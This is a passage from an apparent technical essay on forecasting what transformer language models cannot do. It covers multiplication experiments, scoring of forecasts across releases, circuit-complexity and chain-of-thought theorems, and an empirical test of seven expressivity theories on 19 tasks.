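If Gwern's rule is taken strictly, every failure can be excused, because nobody can try every prompt. A forecaster can avoid this by stating how much effort counts as a fair attempt. Fine-tuning, or further training on the task itself, is a more demanding check than prompting. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri, Lu and colleagues spent about $50,000 training GPT-3 on multiplication for 420,000 steps, continuing long after it had mastered the problem sizes in its training data. It got no better at larger sizes. This is much stronger evidence than a few failed prompts, but it covers only one model and one way of training it.

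### Predictions that rivals also accept

A precise forecast can still test very little. Marcus's critics would have agreed with him that ChatGPT would make mistakes on 20-digit multiplication in 2023, so those mistakes could not show who was right. The usual measure of how well a result separates two explanations is the probability of the result if the first is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. A ratio close to 1 means the result favours neither.

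Marcus's main evidence is that accuracy falls as numbers get longer, but we would expect this both from a model that lacks the multiplication algorithm and from one that has it but applies it carelessly. Suppose a model has learned the algorithm but makes a slip in 1% of its single-digit multiplications. Multiplying two five-digit numbers takes 25 of these, so the model will get 0.99²⁵, or about 78%, of such problems right. The figure falls to 37% for ten-digit numbers and 2% for twenty-digit numbers. A person working by hand would show the same kind of decline.

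The two explanations imply different results on problems just beyond the training data. The GPT-3 model that Dziri and colleagues trained was almost perfect on the problem sizes in its training data, which took at most nine single-digit multiplications. Its accuracy fell sharply on sizes missing from that data, including four digits by three, which takes only twelve. If slips were the whole explanation, a model that got 99% of the smaller problems right should have got almost 99% of the larger ones right too. This result strongly supports Marcus's explanation, at least for GPT-3.

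A model's failure doesn't show that the architecture was responsible, because the usual way of training transformers might be at fault. It is hard to tell which from the errors alone. Dziri and colleagues expected models to find shortcuts for the first and last digits of a product, since the last digit depends only on the last digits of the two factors. The middle digits depend on many more digits, and models struggle with them, according to the survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026). But we would expect them to struggle whether transformers cannot compute the middle digits or merely fail to learn how.

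Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, ran an experiment that separates the two explanations. They trained a very small, two-layer transformer on four-digit multiplication in two ways. In ordinary training, it saw only the problems and answers, and it got less than 1% of new problems right. A twelve-layer network did no better, as we would expect under either explanation.

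They then trained the two-layer network with implicit chain of thought, a method tested earlier in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024). The network first learns from examples with every step written out. The trainers then remove the steps a few at a time until only the problem and the answer remain, so the network has to do the intermediate work internally. After this training, the network got 100% of the problems right without writing any steps. The architecture could not have been the obstacle, because changing the training was enough to fix the failure.

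Bai and colleagues also reached perfect accuracy without showing the network any written steps, by training it to predict the running sum of the digit products. With ordinary training, the network had failed to learn the middle digits, which require combining information from digits far apart in the text. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes this difficulty to the input format, arguing that the digits are far apart only because transformers receive numbers as a single line of text. It proposes a design that arranges the digit products in a grid and reportedly needs only 321 parameters. That design is not a transformer, so its success would not test the forecast in the table, but it could give engineers a reason to change the architecture.

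### Grading the multiplication forecast

Correct answers that a model gives with the help of tools have no bearing on Marcus's claim, because he had exempted hybrid systems from it. The other evidence falls into two groups, depending on whether the model could write out its steps.

Models that write out their steps have become much better at multiplication. In 2023 Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit multiplications right, and that accuracy fell to nearly zero as the numbers grew. Training GPT-3 on worked solutions did not help it with larger numbers. They concluded that models that generate text one token at a time face a fundamental difficulty, which telling them to work step by step cannot remove. In AIhub's *Why ChatGPT struggles with math* (2024), Deng reported that GPT-4o struggled even with four-digit numbers, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1 struggled mainly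 beyond nine digits. OpenAI had trained o1 to reason in steps rather than just telling it to, but o1 also generates its text one token at a time.

The most recent results come from *LLM Mental Math* (2025), an informal test of seven multiplications of increasing length. In the first run, in May 2025, no model appeared to solve the hardest one, 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. An earlier summary of the test, *Are LLMs any good at mental math*, puts average accuracy at 96% for the easiest problem and 0% for this one. But the answer key was wrong because the tester had calculated it in JavaScript, which rounds numbers that large. After correcting the key, the tester ran newer models in June 2026, and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all seven problems right in all five attempts.

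Even a perfect score on this test would not refute the forecast in the table. The test reuses the same seven problems, some of them well-known examples whose answers may appear in training data, and it stops at nine digits. It is also unclear from the published results whether the models could use tools. The forecast has not yet been refuted, mainly because none of these tests went as far as 20 or 40 digits. But the range that models could handle grew from about four digits with GPT-4o to nine with o1, so a forecaster in 2026 has little reason to expect the forecast to hold for long.

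If Marcus had made the weaker prediction that no LLM would usually multiply five-digit numbers correctly, MathGLM's 85% accuracy, reported in the same post, would already have refuted it. A stronger prediction, that no transformer can multiply four-digit numbers without written steps, was refuted when Bai and colleagues trained a small network to do this.

General-purpose models still do much worse without written steps. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models get over 90% of three-digit problems right without reasoning, but even frontier models can't solve five-digit problems. Bolton and colleagues gave five small models nearly 17,000 problems, of up to three digits by four, and let them write only the answer. The models got between 25% and 61% right. The test used a bare prompt and a temperature of zero, so other settings might have produced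 better scores.

The claim that an LLM never learns the algorithm is harder to grade, since it concerns what happens inside the network. Bai and colleagues found that their successful network computed products of pairs of digits, stored them and retrieved them when it needed them. This looks much more like long multiplication than like matching to similar examples, although the network worked only with four-digit numbers. A small Qwen model studied by Bolton and colleagues seems to have learned part of the structure of multiplication. When it got the tens digit wrong, its answer for that digit was still correctly odd or even 93% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. Models from the Llama and Gemma families showed no such pattern.

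The claim was largely right about the models available to Marcus, which failed at multiplication even after heavy training. It was wrong to say "never" of transformers in general if the network Bai and colleagues examined counts as having learned an algorithm. That depends on whether the algorithm has to work for numbers of every length, so the table specifies the lengths.

### Scoring a failure over successive releases

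Since nobody can confirm a limit forecast by waiting, a forecaster can instead give a probability that the failure will persist in each new release. Suppose that it persists in three releases and disappears in the fourth. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the failure persisted and 0 if it didn't. For a constant forecast of 0.9 it is

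(0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.9²) ÷ 4 = 0.21

The log score is the sum of the natural logarithms of the probabilities that the forecaster gave to the outcomes that occurred. For the same forecast, it is 3 × ln 0.9 + ln 0.1, or about −2.6.

| Forecast that the failure persists | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (closer to zero is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.245 | −4.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.21 | −2.6 |
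| 0.75 | 0.19 | −2.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −2.8 |

The forecaster who said 0.99 favored the correct outcome three times out of four, but did only slightly better than a constant forecast of 0.5 on the Brier score and much worse on the log score. In hindsight, the best constant forecast was 0.75, the share of releases in which the failure persisted. A forecaster who said "never", meaning a probability of 1 that the failure would persist, would have a Brier score of 0.25, the same as forecasting 0.5, and an infinitely bad log score.

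Extreme confidence hurts a forecaster's score much more when the forecast is wrong than it helps when the forecast is right. Raising the probability that a failure will persist from 0.9 to 0.99 improves the log score by about 0.1 for each release in which the failure persists, but worsens it by 2.3 when the failure disappears. The failure would have to persist for 25 releases before disappearing for 0.99 to earn a better total score than 0.9, or for 18 releases under the Brier score. A forecast of 0.99 is still right for someone with a sound proof that covers the systems in question, but a run of observed failures seldom justifies it.

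These scores treat the forecast as constant, although a forecaster should learn from each release. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that a limit is real. If it is, every release will fail. If it isn't, each release has a 30% chance of removing the failure. The forecast that the failure will persist in the first release should be 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88. After three failures, the probability that the limit is real rises to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7³), or about 81%, and the forecast for the fourth release rises to 0.94. Further failures would bring the forecast closer to 1, but it would never reach 1.

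Even this calculation assumes that, if the limit isn't real, each release is a fresh chance to remove the failure. But successive models often share most of their training data and methods, so three failures in a row may be little more informative than testing the same model three times. A change in method can then remove the failure from many models in a short time. Training models to reason in steps removed much of the failure at multiplication, after several releases in which greater size had not been enough. The earlier failures were little help in predicting this because they had all occurred under the older method.

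The choice of releases also affects the score. A forecaster who counts every minor update can collect many easy successes before the one release that matters. The forecaster should therefore specify in advance which models will be tested and when, for example the strongest model from each of four developers on 1 January every year. The strongest model is a better choice than the newest, because newer models are not always better. In the June 2026 run of *LLM Mental Math*, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite got only 10 of its 35 answers right, but that result has no bearing on a claim that no model can do the task.

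## What can be proved about what transformers cannot compute?

Most proofs about what transformers cannot compute concern a single pass, with no steps written out. They rest on the fixed number of layers.

Within each layer, a transformer computes the results for all positions at the same time, because no position needs another's result from that layer. A transformer with 100 layers therefore puts a prompt of ten tokens and a prompt of 100,000 tokens through the same 100 rounds of computation. The longer prompt requires far more arithmetic, but the extra work is done in parallel. A person following instructions one by one takes more steps for a longer list, but a transformer cannot do this in a single pass. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* that the usual improvements, such as faster attention and networks that activate only part of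 their weights, do not change this depth.

Many long tasks don't need many steps in sequence. For example, a thousand people can each check one page of a book at the same time. To prove a limit, theorists have to find a task that nobody can split up this way.

### Circuits of constant depth

Computer scientists study this question with Boolean circuits. A circuit consists of gates that each compute one bit, a 0 or a 1, from other bits. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate reverses its single input. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Each circuit takes inputs of only one length, so theorists study families with one circuit for every input length n and measure how size and depth grow with n.

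The class AC⁰ contains the problems that such families can solve with constant depth and a size that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. The AND and OR gates may have any number of inputs. AC⁰ circuits can add two numbers of any length, even though a carry may travel all the way from the last digit to the first. A carry reaches a digit if some position to its right produces one and every position in between passes it on, and a few layers of gates can check all the possibilities at once. (Yuan and colleagues list multi-digit addition among the tasks that transformers of fixed depth cannot do, but the circuit results they cite don't imply this.)

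Theorists proved in the early 1980s that AC⁰ circuits cannot compute parity, which means deciding whether the number of 1s in a string is even. The class TC⁰ also allows threshold gates, which output 1 if at least k of their inputs are 1, and these make parity easy to compute. One row of gates checks whether the string has at least one 1, at least two, and so on up to n, the length of the string. The next row finds the exact number, because a string has exactly three 1s if it has at least three but not at least four. A final OR gate outputs 1 if that number is even.

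Constant-depth threshold circuits can also multiply, so the best-known bounds on transformers don't settle whether a transformer could multiply numbers of any length in a single pass.

NC¹ is the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with depth proportional to the logarithm of n. It includes everything in TC⁰. Most specialists believe it also includes problems outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved this. The limit on tracking objects described below depends on that assumption.

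### Parity and the type of attention

*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) contains the first published proofs of limits on what transformers can compute. One of its tasks is parity, which means deciding whether a count is even or odd. Parity also appears in famous theorems about the perceptron, an early neural network. It matters for logic because a statement with an even number of negations means the same as one with none.

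Each layer of a transformer runs several attention operations in parallel, called heads. Hahn first assumed hard attention, in which a head takes information only from the position with the highest relevance score. Under that assumption, someone who knows the weights can fix a small share of the input bits so that the heads in the first layer attend to them. Each result of that layer then depends on only a few bits. Repeating this for every layer makes the final output depend on a limited number of bits, however long the string is. Most of the bits left free then have no effect on the output, but flipping any one of them changes the parity, so the transformer computes the wrong parity for some strings.

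The proof makes no assumptions about the size of the weights or what the network computes between attention steps. It applies only to tasks where no small set of input symbols can determine the answer. For example, a hard-attention transformer can check whether a string is all 1s, because one head can search for a 0.

Hahn proved a weaker result for soft attention, which actual language models use and which mixes information from all positions in proportion to their scores. If the weights stay the same, the effect of changing one input symbol shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the length of the string. For example, if a head averages 10,000 bits, flipping one bit changes its output by only 0.0001. As strings get longer, the network's predictions for strings with an even number of 1s and those with an odd number become almost identical, and its average loss approaches that of guessing.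 Its accuracy can still be 100%, however, if it always gives the correct answer a probability of 50.01%.

Even the result about the penalty depends on whether the transformer uses layer normalization, as most do. Layer normalization rescales the numbers at each position and can magnify a tiny difference. In 2022 David Chiang and Peter Cholak used it to hand-build a transformer that computes parity correctly and with high confidence. Kolaitis and Sengupta warn in their 2026 survey of the field, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, that the way a theorist models layer normalization can greatly change what the network can compute. A forecast that transformers can't compute parity in a single pass is therefore sound only for hard attention.

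### Keeping track of five objects

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves a limit that also holds for soft attention. TC⁰ circuits can simulate any transformer that has a fixed number of layers and stores each value with a number of bits proportional to log n, so no such transformer can solve a problem outside TC⁰ in a single pass. The proof works because attention consists of sums, products and divisions, all of which threshold circuits can compute at constant depth.

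The assumption about precision is fairly generous. Log n bits are enough to record any position in an input of n tokens, which is about 20 bits for a million tokens. Real models use a fixed number of bits, typically 16 or 32, regardless of input length. Earlier proofs that transformers could perform any computation assumed unlimited precision. But *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the bound to precision far beyond what is practical, so more exact arithmetic is not a realistic way to overcome it.

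The clearest consequence concerns tracking a changing situation. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) includes a typical test, in which five objects sit in places A to E, a list of instructions swaps two of them at a time, and the model has to work out where everything ends up. The model can't find the answer by counting how often each swap occurs, because the order matters. If A holds a book, B a key and C a coin, swapping A with B and then B with C leaves the key in A, but swapping B with C first and then A with B leaves the coin there.

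With two objects, counting the swaps is enough, because the result depends only on whether their number is odd or even. Constant-depth transformers can also handle three or four objects, through more elaborate shortcuts that no longer work with five. As *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) recounts, David Barrington proved in 1986 that combining rearrangements of five objects is among the hardest problems in NC¹. A constant-depth threshold circuit for this task would yield such circuits for every problem in NC¹. So if TC⁰ differs from NC¹, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can do the task in a single pass for lists of every length.

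If the two classes were the same, the argument would fail. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that transformers could provide evidence on the conjecture that the classes differ. If a transformer trained on such a task generalized perfectly to harder cases, that would be a hint that the task is in TC⁰ after all.

The theorem doesn't specify the length at which failures begin. A network could combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A thousand swaps would take about ten rounds and a million about twenty. A transformer with several dozen layers may well be deep enough for this, if it learns the method in training. Merrill and Sabharwal stress that their bounds apply only to large enough inputs.

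Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the limit to parallelism rather than to attention itself, and they speculate that any equally parallel architecture will have similar limits. Developers can train transformers on enormous amounts of text because computers process all positions at once. A recurrent network, an older design that reads one token at a time and updates an internal state, can track the five objects easily, but is harder to train on that scale because it is sequential. A forecast based on parallelism may therefore also apply to many possible successors of the transformer. Quanta Magazine reports similar limits for state-space models, one of the proposed alternatives.

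### Combining two facts

Attention also limits how much information can reach one position. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) uses this limit to study questions such as "what is the profession of John's mother?" The prompt first states who each person's mother is and then what each mother does for a living. To answer, the network has to compose two functions, g from people to mothers and f from mothers to professions.

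In the proof, three imaginary people work together. Faye knows f, Grace knows g, and Xavier has to answer the question. Faye and Grace can send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Grace tells him that John's mother is Helen. Faye doesn't know that Xavier needs Helen's profession, so she has to describe all of f. With n mothers and n professions there are nⁿ possible functions, so identifying one takes n log₂ n bits. If Faye sends fewer bits, at least two functions will produce the same message, and Xavier can't tell which is the right one.

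A single attention layer gives Faye only a short message. The result of a head is a weighted average, which is a fraction with a sum over all tokens on the top and another on the bottom. Faye can add up the contributions of her own tokens and send just the totals, d numbers for the top and one for the bottom, with p bits each. For H heads this comes to H(d + 1)p bits. If the layer always answered correctly, Xavier could do so too with a message of this length. The layer must therefore make mistakes whenever

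H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

Peng described the condition to Quanta Magazine in terms of the layer's total number of parameters, but the theorem uses this smaller quantity. A layer of GPT-3's dimensions has 96 heads with d = 128, and at 16 bits per number the message has 96 × 129 × 16, or about 198,000, bits. The theorem then applies once the prompt covers a little over 14,000 people. The error rate that it guarantees is

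(1 − H(d + 1)p ÷ (n log₂ n)) ÷ 3

so the guarantee never exceeds one third, and it assumes that the professions are random. If all the mothers were doctors, Faye could describe f in a few words.

With unlimited precision, p is infinite and this argument fails. *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision* (2024) uses a different technique to prove a limit for one layer in that case too. Adding a second layer removes the limit, because the first layer can bring "Helen" to the position of the question and the second can use it to look up her profession. Current language models have dozens of layers, so the theorem doesn't predict whether they will answer such questions correctly.

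Peng and colleagues give a conditional result for deeper networks. A computer can carry out a transformer's single pass with working memory proportional to log n. If the widely accepted conjecture L ≠ NL is true, this is too little memory for certain problems, such as deciding whether a chain of permitted steps leads from a starting point to a goal. No transformer with a fixed number of layers could then solve every case of these problems in a single pass.

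The theorem by Peng and colleagues concerns a network that has to evaluate any circuit it receives. Multiplication is a much easier special case, which lies within TC⁰, so the theorem can't explain why models fail at it. Peng and colleagues nevertheless think it largely explains the multiplication failures that Dziri and colleagues observed, since multiplying is a case of evaluating a circuit. They also describe complexity results of this type as "mere warnings", because the proofs don't show how large a problem has to be before the difficulty appears.

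### Several layers without a conjecture

*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) gave the first proof of a limit on transformers with several layers that doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture. The task is to apply L functions in sequence, where most steps need both the previous result and another item from the question. The function needed last comes first in the prompt, and the question comes at the end.

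The proof covers decoders, the type of transformer behind today's chatbots, in which each token draws information only from itself and earlier ones. The tokens that describe the last function therefore can't take in the question or any of the intermediate results. Chen and colleagues proved that a decoder with L layers cannot complete the chain if

Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

where n is now the length of the prompt. One more layer is enough to solve the task, even in a fairly small network.

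For two layers the exponent is 1/256, so with a prompt of a million tokens the right-hand side is about 1.06. For two layers of GPT-3's dimensions, the theorem applies only to prompts whose length in tokens is a number with more than 1,300 digits. The result proves that extra size can't always make up for missing depth, but it can't be used to predict a failure in any language model that a company could build.

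*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) points out that the functions in this proof take two inputs. It seems to be an open question whether a similar bound holds for ordinary chains of facts, such as the birthplace of the teacher of John's mother. Encoders, in which tokens draw information from both directions, need only about log L layers for the same chain, so the bound does not hold for them. A comparable proof for encoders would require a breakthrough in circuit theory.

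### What a chain of thought adds

Each token of a chain of thought requires another pass through the network, so the number of sequential steps grows with the length of the chain, and the limits on a single pass no longer apply to the whole computation.

In the five-object task, the model can write the positions of all five objects after each swap. Each new line depends only on the previous line and the next instruction, and a network of one or two layers can combine those. 1,000 swaps then take 1,000 lines of text instead of a deeper network. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) extends this to every circuit. The model writes the value of one gate at a time and looks back at earlier values to compute the next, so T written steps are enough for a circuit with T gates.

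*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) showed that a transformer can simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing one token for each step of the machine. Given enough steps, it can therefore carry out any computation. The paper also showed how a transformer's power depends on the number of steps allowed.

| Written steps for an input of n tokens | What the transformer can solve | Example |
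|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | Cannot track five objects through lists of every length, if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
| Proportional to log n | Only problems that need working memory proportional to log n | Cannot always tell whether a route exists through one-way streets, if L ≠ NL |
| Proportional to n | Every task that requires keeping track of a fixed number of possible states | Can track five objects, which have 120 possible arrangements |
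| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in that kind of time | Can find routes and solve systems of linear equations |

The positive results have assumptions too. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses an idealized form of attention and a slightly modified layer normalization. Its precision must grow with the logarithm of the length of the whole text, including the written steps. Actual models have fixed precision and a maximum text length, so none can perform every computation. Even for problems within the table's limits, the number of steps could be impractically large.

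Theorists can also prove that some tasks need a chain of thought of at least a certain length. Peng and colleagues showed that a single transformer layer needs a number of steps at least proportional to √(n/(Hdp)) to apply a function repeatedly. This bound is weak for large models. With the constant from their proof and GPT-3's dimensions, n must reach about two billion before the bound reaches even one step.

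*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) gives a stronger result. With hard attention, parity, multiplication, finding the median and finding a path through a network all need a number of written steps at least roughly proportional to input length. This bound doesn't hold for parity with soft attention, since Chiang and Cholak's transformer computes parity without any written steps. Much higher bounds are out of reach for now. A proof that some task requires n² written steps on inputs of length n would also show that Turing machines need about that many, and theorists have found such proofs extremely difficult even for problems they believe to be far harder.

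### What training can find

The theorems so far concern expressivity rather than learnability. Developers consistently have trouble training transformers to compute parity, for example, although suitable weights exist.

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) explains this in terms of sensitivity. The average sensitivity of a task is the number of input bits that would change the answer if flipped one at a time, averaged over all inputs. For parity on n bits it is n, because flipping any bit changes the answer. For majority, which asks whether more than half of the bits are 1, it is only about 8 when n is 100, because flipping one bit can change the answer only when the numbers of 0s and 1s are almost equal.

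A soft-attention network that averages over a long input has to magnify tiny differences to compute parity. This also magnifies small errors in its weights, so a slight change to the weights ruins its answers. Hahn and Rofin proved that, for highly sensitive tasks such as parity, the training penalty rises very steeply as the weights move away from a solution. In their experiments, this rise became steeper for parity as the inputs grew longer, but changed little for majority. As *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) summarizes the finding, these solutions occupy only a small part of the space of possible weights, so training is unlikely to reach one.

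This explains what the circuit bounds cannot, since parity lies within TC⁰. It is also consistent with the observation in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) that small transformers fail to fit even their training examples for parity.

Writing out intermediate steps makes parity easier to learn as well as to express. A model can write the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on. Each new value depends on only two bits, the previous value and the next input bit, so no single step is very sensitive. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, proved that intermediate steps make learning easier for a one-layer transformer that has to find the parity of a selected group of bits. Standard training methods need a very large number of updates without intermediate results in the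 training data, but a single update is enough when the data includes them and the correct earlier steps are supplied during training. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a similar advantage for the parity of all the bits.

Limits on what a model can learn therefore depend on its training method as well as its architecture, as in Bai and colleagues' multiplication experiment. Forecasters who rely on sensitivity should state their assumption that the model learns from questions and answers alone, because developers can avoid the difficulty by supplying the steps.

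### Forecasts that the theorems support

The TC⁰ bound supports the forecast that, if TC⁰ differs from NC¹, every transformer with fixed weights that answers in a single pass, without writing out steps, has some number of swaps beyond which it will make mistakes in tracking five objects.

For any given length, a transformer with enough layers can succeed, so the theorem does not support a prediction that next year's models will fail a test of 1,000 swaps.

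The forecast doesn't cover a chatbot that can write as many steps as it needs, but it does apply if the developer limits the length of the chatbot's reasoning. A model limited to writing 10,000 tokens runs the network at most 10,000 times, and a fixed number of constant-depth circuits in a row still has constant depth. If the conjecture is true, such a model must also fail on long enough lists, though these may be longer than any input it accepts. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that theorists allow inputs of any length, whereas real models have a large but fixed maximum, such as 256,000 tokens.

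Forecasting the resources a model needs might be more useful. If a model has to answer immediately, the longest list it can handle should depend more on its number of layers than on its total parameters. If it can write out its steps, the amount it writes should grow with the length of the list. The theorems make both predictions plausible, but don't prove either for models and inputs of practical size.

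## Do the proofs predict which tasks real models fail?

The theorems about transformers hold for inputs of unlimited length, so only experiments can show whether the theorems predict failures at the lengths people use. In October 2026 Altabaa and colleagues tested seven theories of what transformers can do against results on 19 tasks. The best theory predicted results well for small transformers trained on one task at a time. For large language models, all seven did worse than guessing that the models would fail every task.

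### Seven theories and 19 tasks

Each theory sorts tasks into easy and hard for a transformer that answers in a single pass. Two are based on the circuit classes AC⁰ and TC⁰, and another on sensitivity. The Star-free theory describes what transformers with hard attention can recognise when each token attends only to earlier ones. C-RASP is a small programming language that can move information between positions only by counting earlier positions that meet some condition. Massively parallel computation (MPC) treats the positions in a text as computers that exchange messages. The bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO) limits how much information can pass from any opening stretch of the input to the rest.

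In some tasks, the model must answer a question about a whole string of bits, such as whether at least half of them are 1. In others, it must find the item at a given position in a list, add two binary numbers, or identify which brackets may come next in a nested expression. In the hop tasks, it must find the last earlier occurrence of the current symbol and move to the symbol after it, doing this one, two or three times. In the graph tasks, it gets a list of links between points and must determine whether a particular link is on the list, or whether a path joins two points.

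Altabaa and colleagues ran three experiments. In the first, they trained a four-layer transformer from scratch on inputs of one length and tested it on new inputs of the same length. In the second, they trained on lengths up to 32 and tested on lengths up to 256, using 27 combinations of model size and method of marking positions. In the third, they gave five existing LLMs, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, a description of each task and three solved examples, with reasoning switched off. A task counted as easy if at least one model scored 90% or more at the longest length, which was 256 for the small transformers and 128 for the LLMs. For most tasks they rescaled the scores so that always giving the same answer would earn 0%.

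The table shows how many predictions matched the results. The totals differ because not every task suited every experiment. The last row, counted from the same results, shows the score for predicting failure on every task.

| Theory | A task is easy if … | Trained length (of 19) | Longer inputs (of 16) | LLMs (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | a program that only counts earlier positions can do it | 16 | 13 | 12 |
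| Star-free | it depends on the order of symbols, without counting in cycles such as odd and even | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| AC⁰ | constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can do it | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| BAPO | a short summary and a few tokens from the first part of the input are enough to finish | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| TC⁰ | constant-depth circuits with threshold gates can do it | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| MPC | computers with little memory can do it in a fixed number of rounds of messages | 10 | 8 | 4 |
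| Sensitivity | the number of bits that would each change the answer grows more slowly than the input | 6 (of 9) | 5 (of 6) | 2 (of 7) |
| None | never | 11 | 10 | 15 |

### Predicting failure every time

For small transformers tested at the input length they were trained on, predicting failure every time does better than TC⁰ and MPC but clearly worse than C-RASP and Star-free. C-RASP differs from this baseline on seven tasks and is right about six of them. Guessing those seven by coin flip would get at least six right about 6% of the time, and C-RASP was the best of seven theories, so this is only moderate evidence that C-RASP can predict which tasks these models fail.

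For LLMs, the baseline gets 15 of 17 tasks right, three more than C-RASP. The LLMs passed only two tasks at the longest length: checking whether all the bits in a string are 1 and checking whether a link is on a list. C-RASP correctly classed the first as easy, but wrongly classed the second as hard and four other tasks as easy. A forecaster who knew only that LLMs do badly at long, exact tasks without reasoning would have done better than one relying on any of the theories.

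Predicting failure every time is an easy baseline to choose in hindsight, since guessing that every task is easy would have scored only 8 of 19 for small transformers and 2 of 17 for LLMs. The baseline's score also depends on the choice of tasks. Altabaa and colleagues deliberately included tasks on which the theories disagree, and the baseline would do badly on tasks that LLMs usually pass. But a theory is useful to a forecaster only if it separates the tasks that models pass from those they fail, and none of the seven did this well for LLMs.

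The theories were right much more often when they predicted failure than when they predicted success. Across all seven theories, 34 of 40 "hard" predictions matched the results at the trained length (85%), compared with 47 of 83 "easy" ones (57%). Some of this 28-point gap arises because more of the tasks were hard, but random guessing would produce a gap of only about 16 percentage points. For LLMs, 38 of 40 "hard" predictions were right, but only 11 of 69 "easy" ones were.

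Part of the difference comes from what "easy" means in each theory. Under AC⁰ and TC⁰, it means only that the theorem doesn't rule the task out. Under other theories, it may mean that someone has designed weights by hand that solve the task, though training may never find them. TC⁰ therefore looks better if we count only the tasks it rules out. It rules out just the two path-finding tasks, assuming the usual conjectures, and every model failed both. But all the other theories that apply to these tasks also rule them out, so the failures don't favor TC⁰ over those theories.

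The scores also depend on the cut-off for counting a task as easy. Small transformers handled brackets nested to any depth at lengths up to 64 pairs but not at 256, so a cut-off at 64 would have made these tasks count as easy, as predicted from TC⁰. A task with one type of bracket counted as easy in the test on longer inputs because one of 135 trained models succeeded. One success is the right standard for testing a claim that no transformer can do a task, but it doesn't tell an engineer what to expect from the next training run.

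All seven theories concern a single pass. When Altabaa and colleagues turned on GPT-5's reasoning at a medium setting, it solved most of the tasks up to length 128, including parity and path-finding, but not the bracket tasks, binary addition or one of the lookup tasks. They think the unusual answer format caused the bracket failures. On binary addition, the model ran out of its token allowance in 3% to 25% of cases, depending on how they presented the numbers. Predicting failure every time would have been a bad forecast with reasoning on. A later section discusses whether a model that reasons still belongs to the class the theories describe.

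### Correct predictions with the wrong explanation

Four of the theories correctly classed parity as hard. Three of them, Star-free, AC⁰ and C-RASP, did so because their idealised transformers can't compute it at every length. But the small transformers failed at length 8, where there are only 256 different strings. Even after training on 65,536 examples, which must have repeated these strings many times, they got only 50% to 59% right on a sample of those examples. Theorems about unlimited lengths can't explain this failure. Altabaa and colleagues think the real cause is a failure of training, and that the fourth theory, sensitivity, comes closest to it.

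Finding a link on a list is a similar task. C-RASP and Star-free classed it as hard, and small transformers failed it when they learned only from the final answer. Altabaa and colleagues then put the question before the list and labelled every link in training as a match or not. With these changes, the same kind of network learned the task at nearly every length, so the architecture was capable of it. One model trained on short lists generalized to length 256.

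C-RASP also predicted that all three hop tasks would be hard, since a program that can only count has no good way to look something up by its content. Small transformers did fail the two-hop and three-hop tasks, but they learned the one-hop task, and some could do it at eight times the training length. Since a transformer can do one such lookup, C-RASP's explanation for the other two failures is doubtful. A forecaster who has the wrong cause may still be right about today's models but will misjudge how long the failure will last.

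Failures in LLMs have further causes. LLMs failed to find the majority bit and to pick out the item at a given position, although small transformers learned both tasks. They succeeded on the list of links, which small transformers failed to learn. Altabaa and colleagues suggest that tokenization, the training data and the need to learn many tasks at once all play a part. None of the seven theories covers these factors.

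### How much text a short prompt can produce

Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, predicted how long a text a model can reproduce exactly from a short prompt, instead of sorting tasks into easy and hard. In their test, called cramming, the prompt consists of m vectors instead of words. Each vector is a list of d numbers, where d is the width of the network. An optimiser adjusts these numbers while the model's weights stay fixed, and the test succeeds if the model then outputs the target text without error.

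The prediction comes from counting. Suppose that every number in the prompt lies between −r and r, and that the model can't distinguish numbers closer together than ε. Each number then has at most 1 + 2r/ε distinguishable values, so the number of distinguishable prompts is at most

(1 + 2r/ε)^(dm)

A model that always picks the most probable token turns each prompt into one text, so it can't produce more texts than this. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are Vⁿ possible texts of n tokens. Some of them must be out of reach once

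n > m · d · ln(1 + 2r/ε) ÷ ln V

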